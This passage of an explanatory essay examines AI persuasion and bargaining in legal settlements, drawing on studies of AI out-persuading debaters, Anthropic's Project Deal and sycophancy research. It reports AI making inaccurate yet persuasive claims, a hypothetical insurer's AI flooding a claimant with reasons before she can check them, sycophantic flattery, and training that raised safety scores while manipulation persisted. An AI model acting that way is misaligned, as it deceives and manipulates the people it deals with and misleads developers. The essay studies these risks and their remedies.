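An AI system may be more persuasive than the people it deals with, whether or not it is honest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was human.

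The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 12.9, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

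The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. It replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made roughly five.

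Participants were poor at noticing false claims. How much they suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as much as accurate ones.

A system told to close a deal could use the same method on a claimant, sending her a dozen reasons to accept before she had checked the first. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. But a signed release is binding, so the system would need to persuade the claimant only until she signed. It is unclear whether a three-day cooling-off period like the one Welsh proposed would be long enough for the effect to fade.

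The experiments did not include negotiators, and nobody had more than £1 at stake in the donation decision. Someone deciding whether to accept $40,000 will probably think harder and may consult a lawyer. She could also use her own AI system to answer the insurer's arguments, though the insurer's system might be stronger.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this kind of inequality among its own staff. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then bargained without consulting the employees again.

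The company ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one all-Opus run counted for real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the seller's advantage was roughly 13 per cent. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

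Most people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

These people could compare the results of all four runs, although they didn't know which model had acted for them. An injured worker would see only one settlement, so she might find a poor result even harder to recognise, much as satisfied claimants in Albuquerque may not have known what they gave up. However, a loss of several thousand dollars may be harder to overlook than a loss of two or three.

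The experiment does not show that a 13 per cent advantage in bargaining over a bicycle would carry over to a $60,000 claim. Both kinds of bargaining have a settlement range, but the law and the evidence also matter in a lawsuit. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices requested by people who gave that instruction. If this holds elsewhere, a client cannot make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Anthropic cites other research that also found an advantage for larger models, but notes a 2025 study in which people's instructions did affect the results.

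### Which remedies work

Within days of withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a launch, even if users liked the model. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI had no results to report when it announced them.

Simple warnings look less promising. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the response less when told it came from an AI, but its approval affected their judgment just as much. Making the response less warm did not reduce the effect either.

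Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The limit on message length and speed in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was the clearest success. A court or regulator could impose a similar limit on any AI that negotiates with someone who has no lawyer. Even with that limit, the AI might be as persuasive as a champion debater, and shorter messages could leave out information the person needs.

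Developers could also reward an assistant for accurate forecasts instead of approval, by comparing what it told claimants with what courts later awarded. This would penalize flattery. But Galanter argued that insurers settle the claims they expect to lose. If so, those claims would be missing from the court awards, and the assistant could become too pessimistic about them.

An easier precaution is for the user to describe the dispute without revealing which side they are on, which gives the assistant less opportunity to flatter them. They could also ask for the other side's best arguments, since Cheng and colleagues found that the approving chatbot was less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues did not test either precaution, and a user who describes the facts unfairly will still get a misleading answer.

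An obvious safeguard for bargaining agents is to require the client's approval before a deal becomes binding. Project Deal did not require this. Approval would stop an agent from buying someone a snowboard they already own, as happened to one employee. But it would do less to prevent a bad price, because most of the people with weaker agents did not seem to realise that they had done worse.
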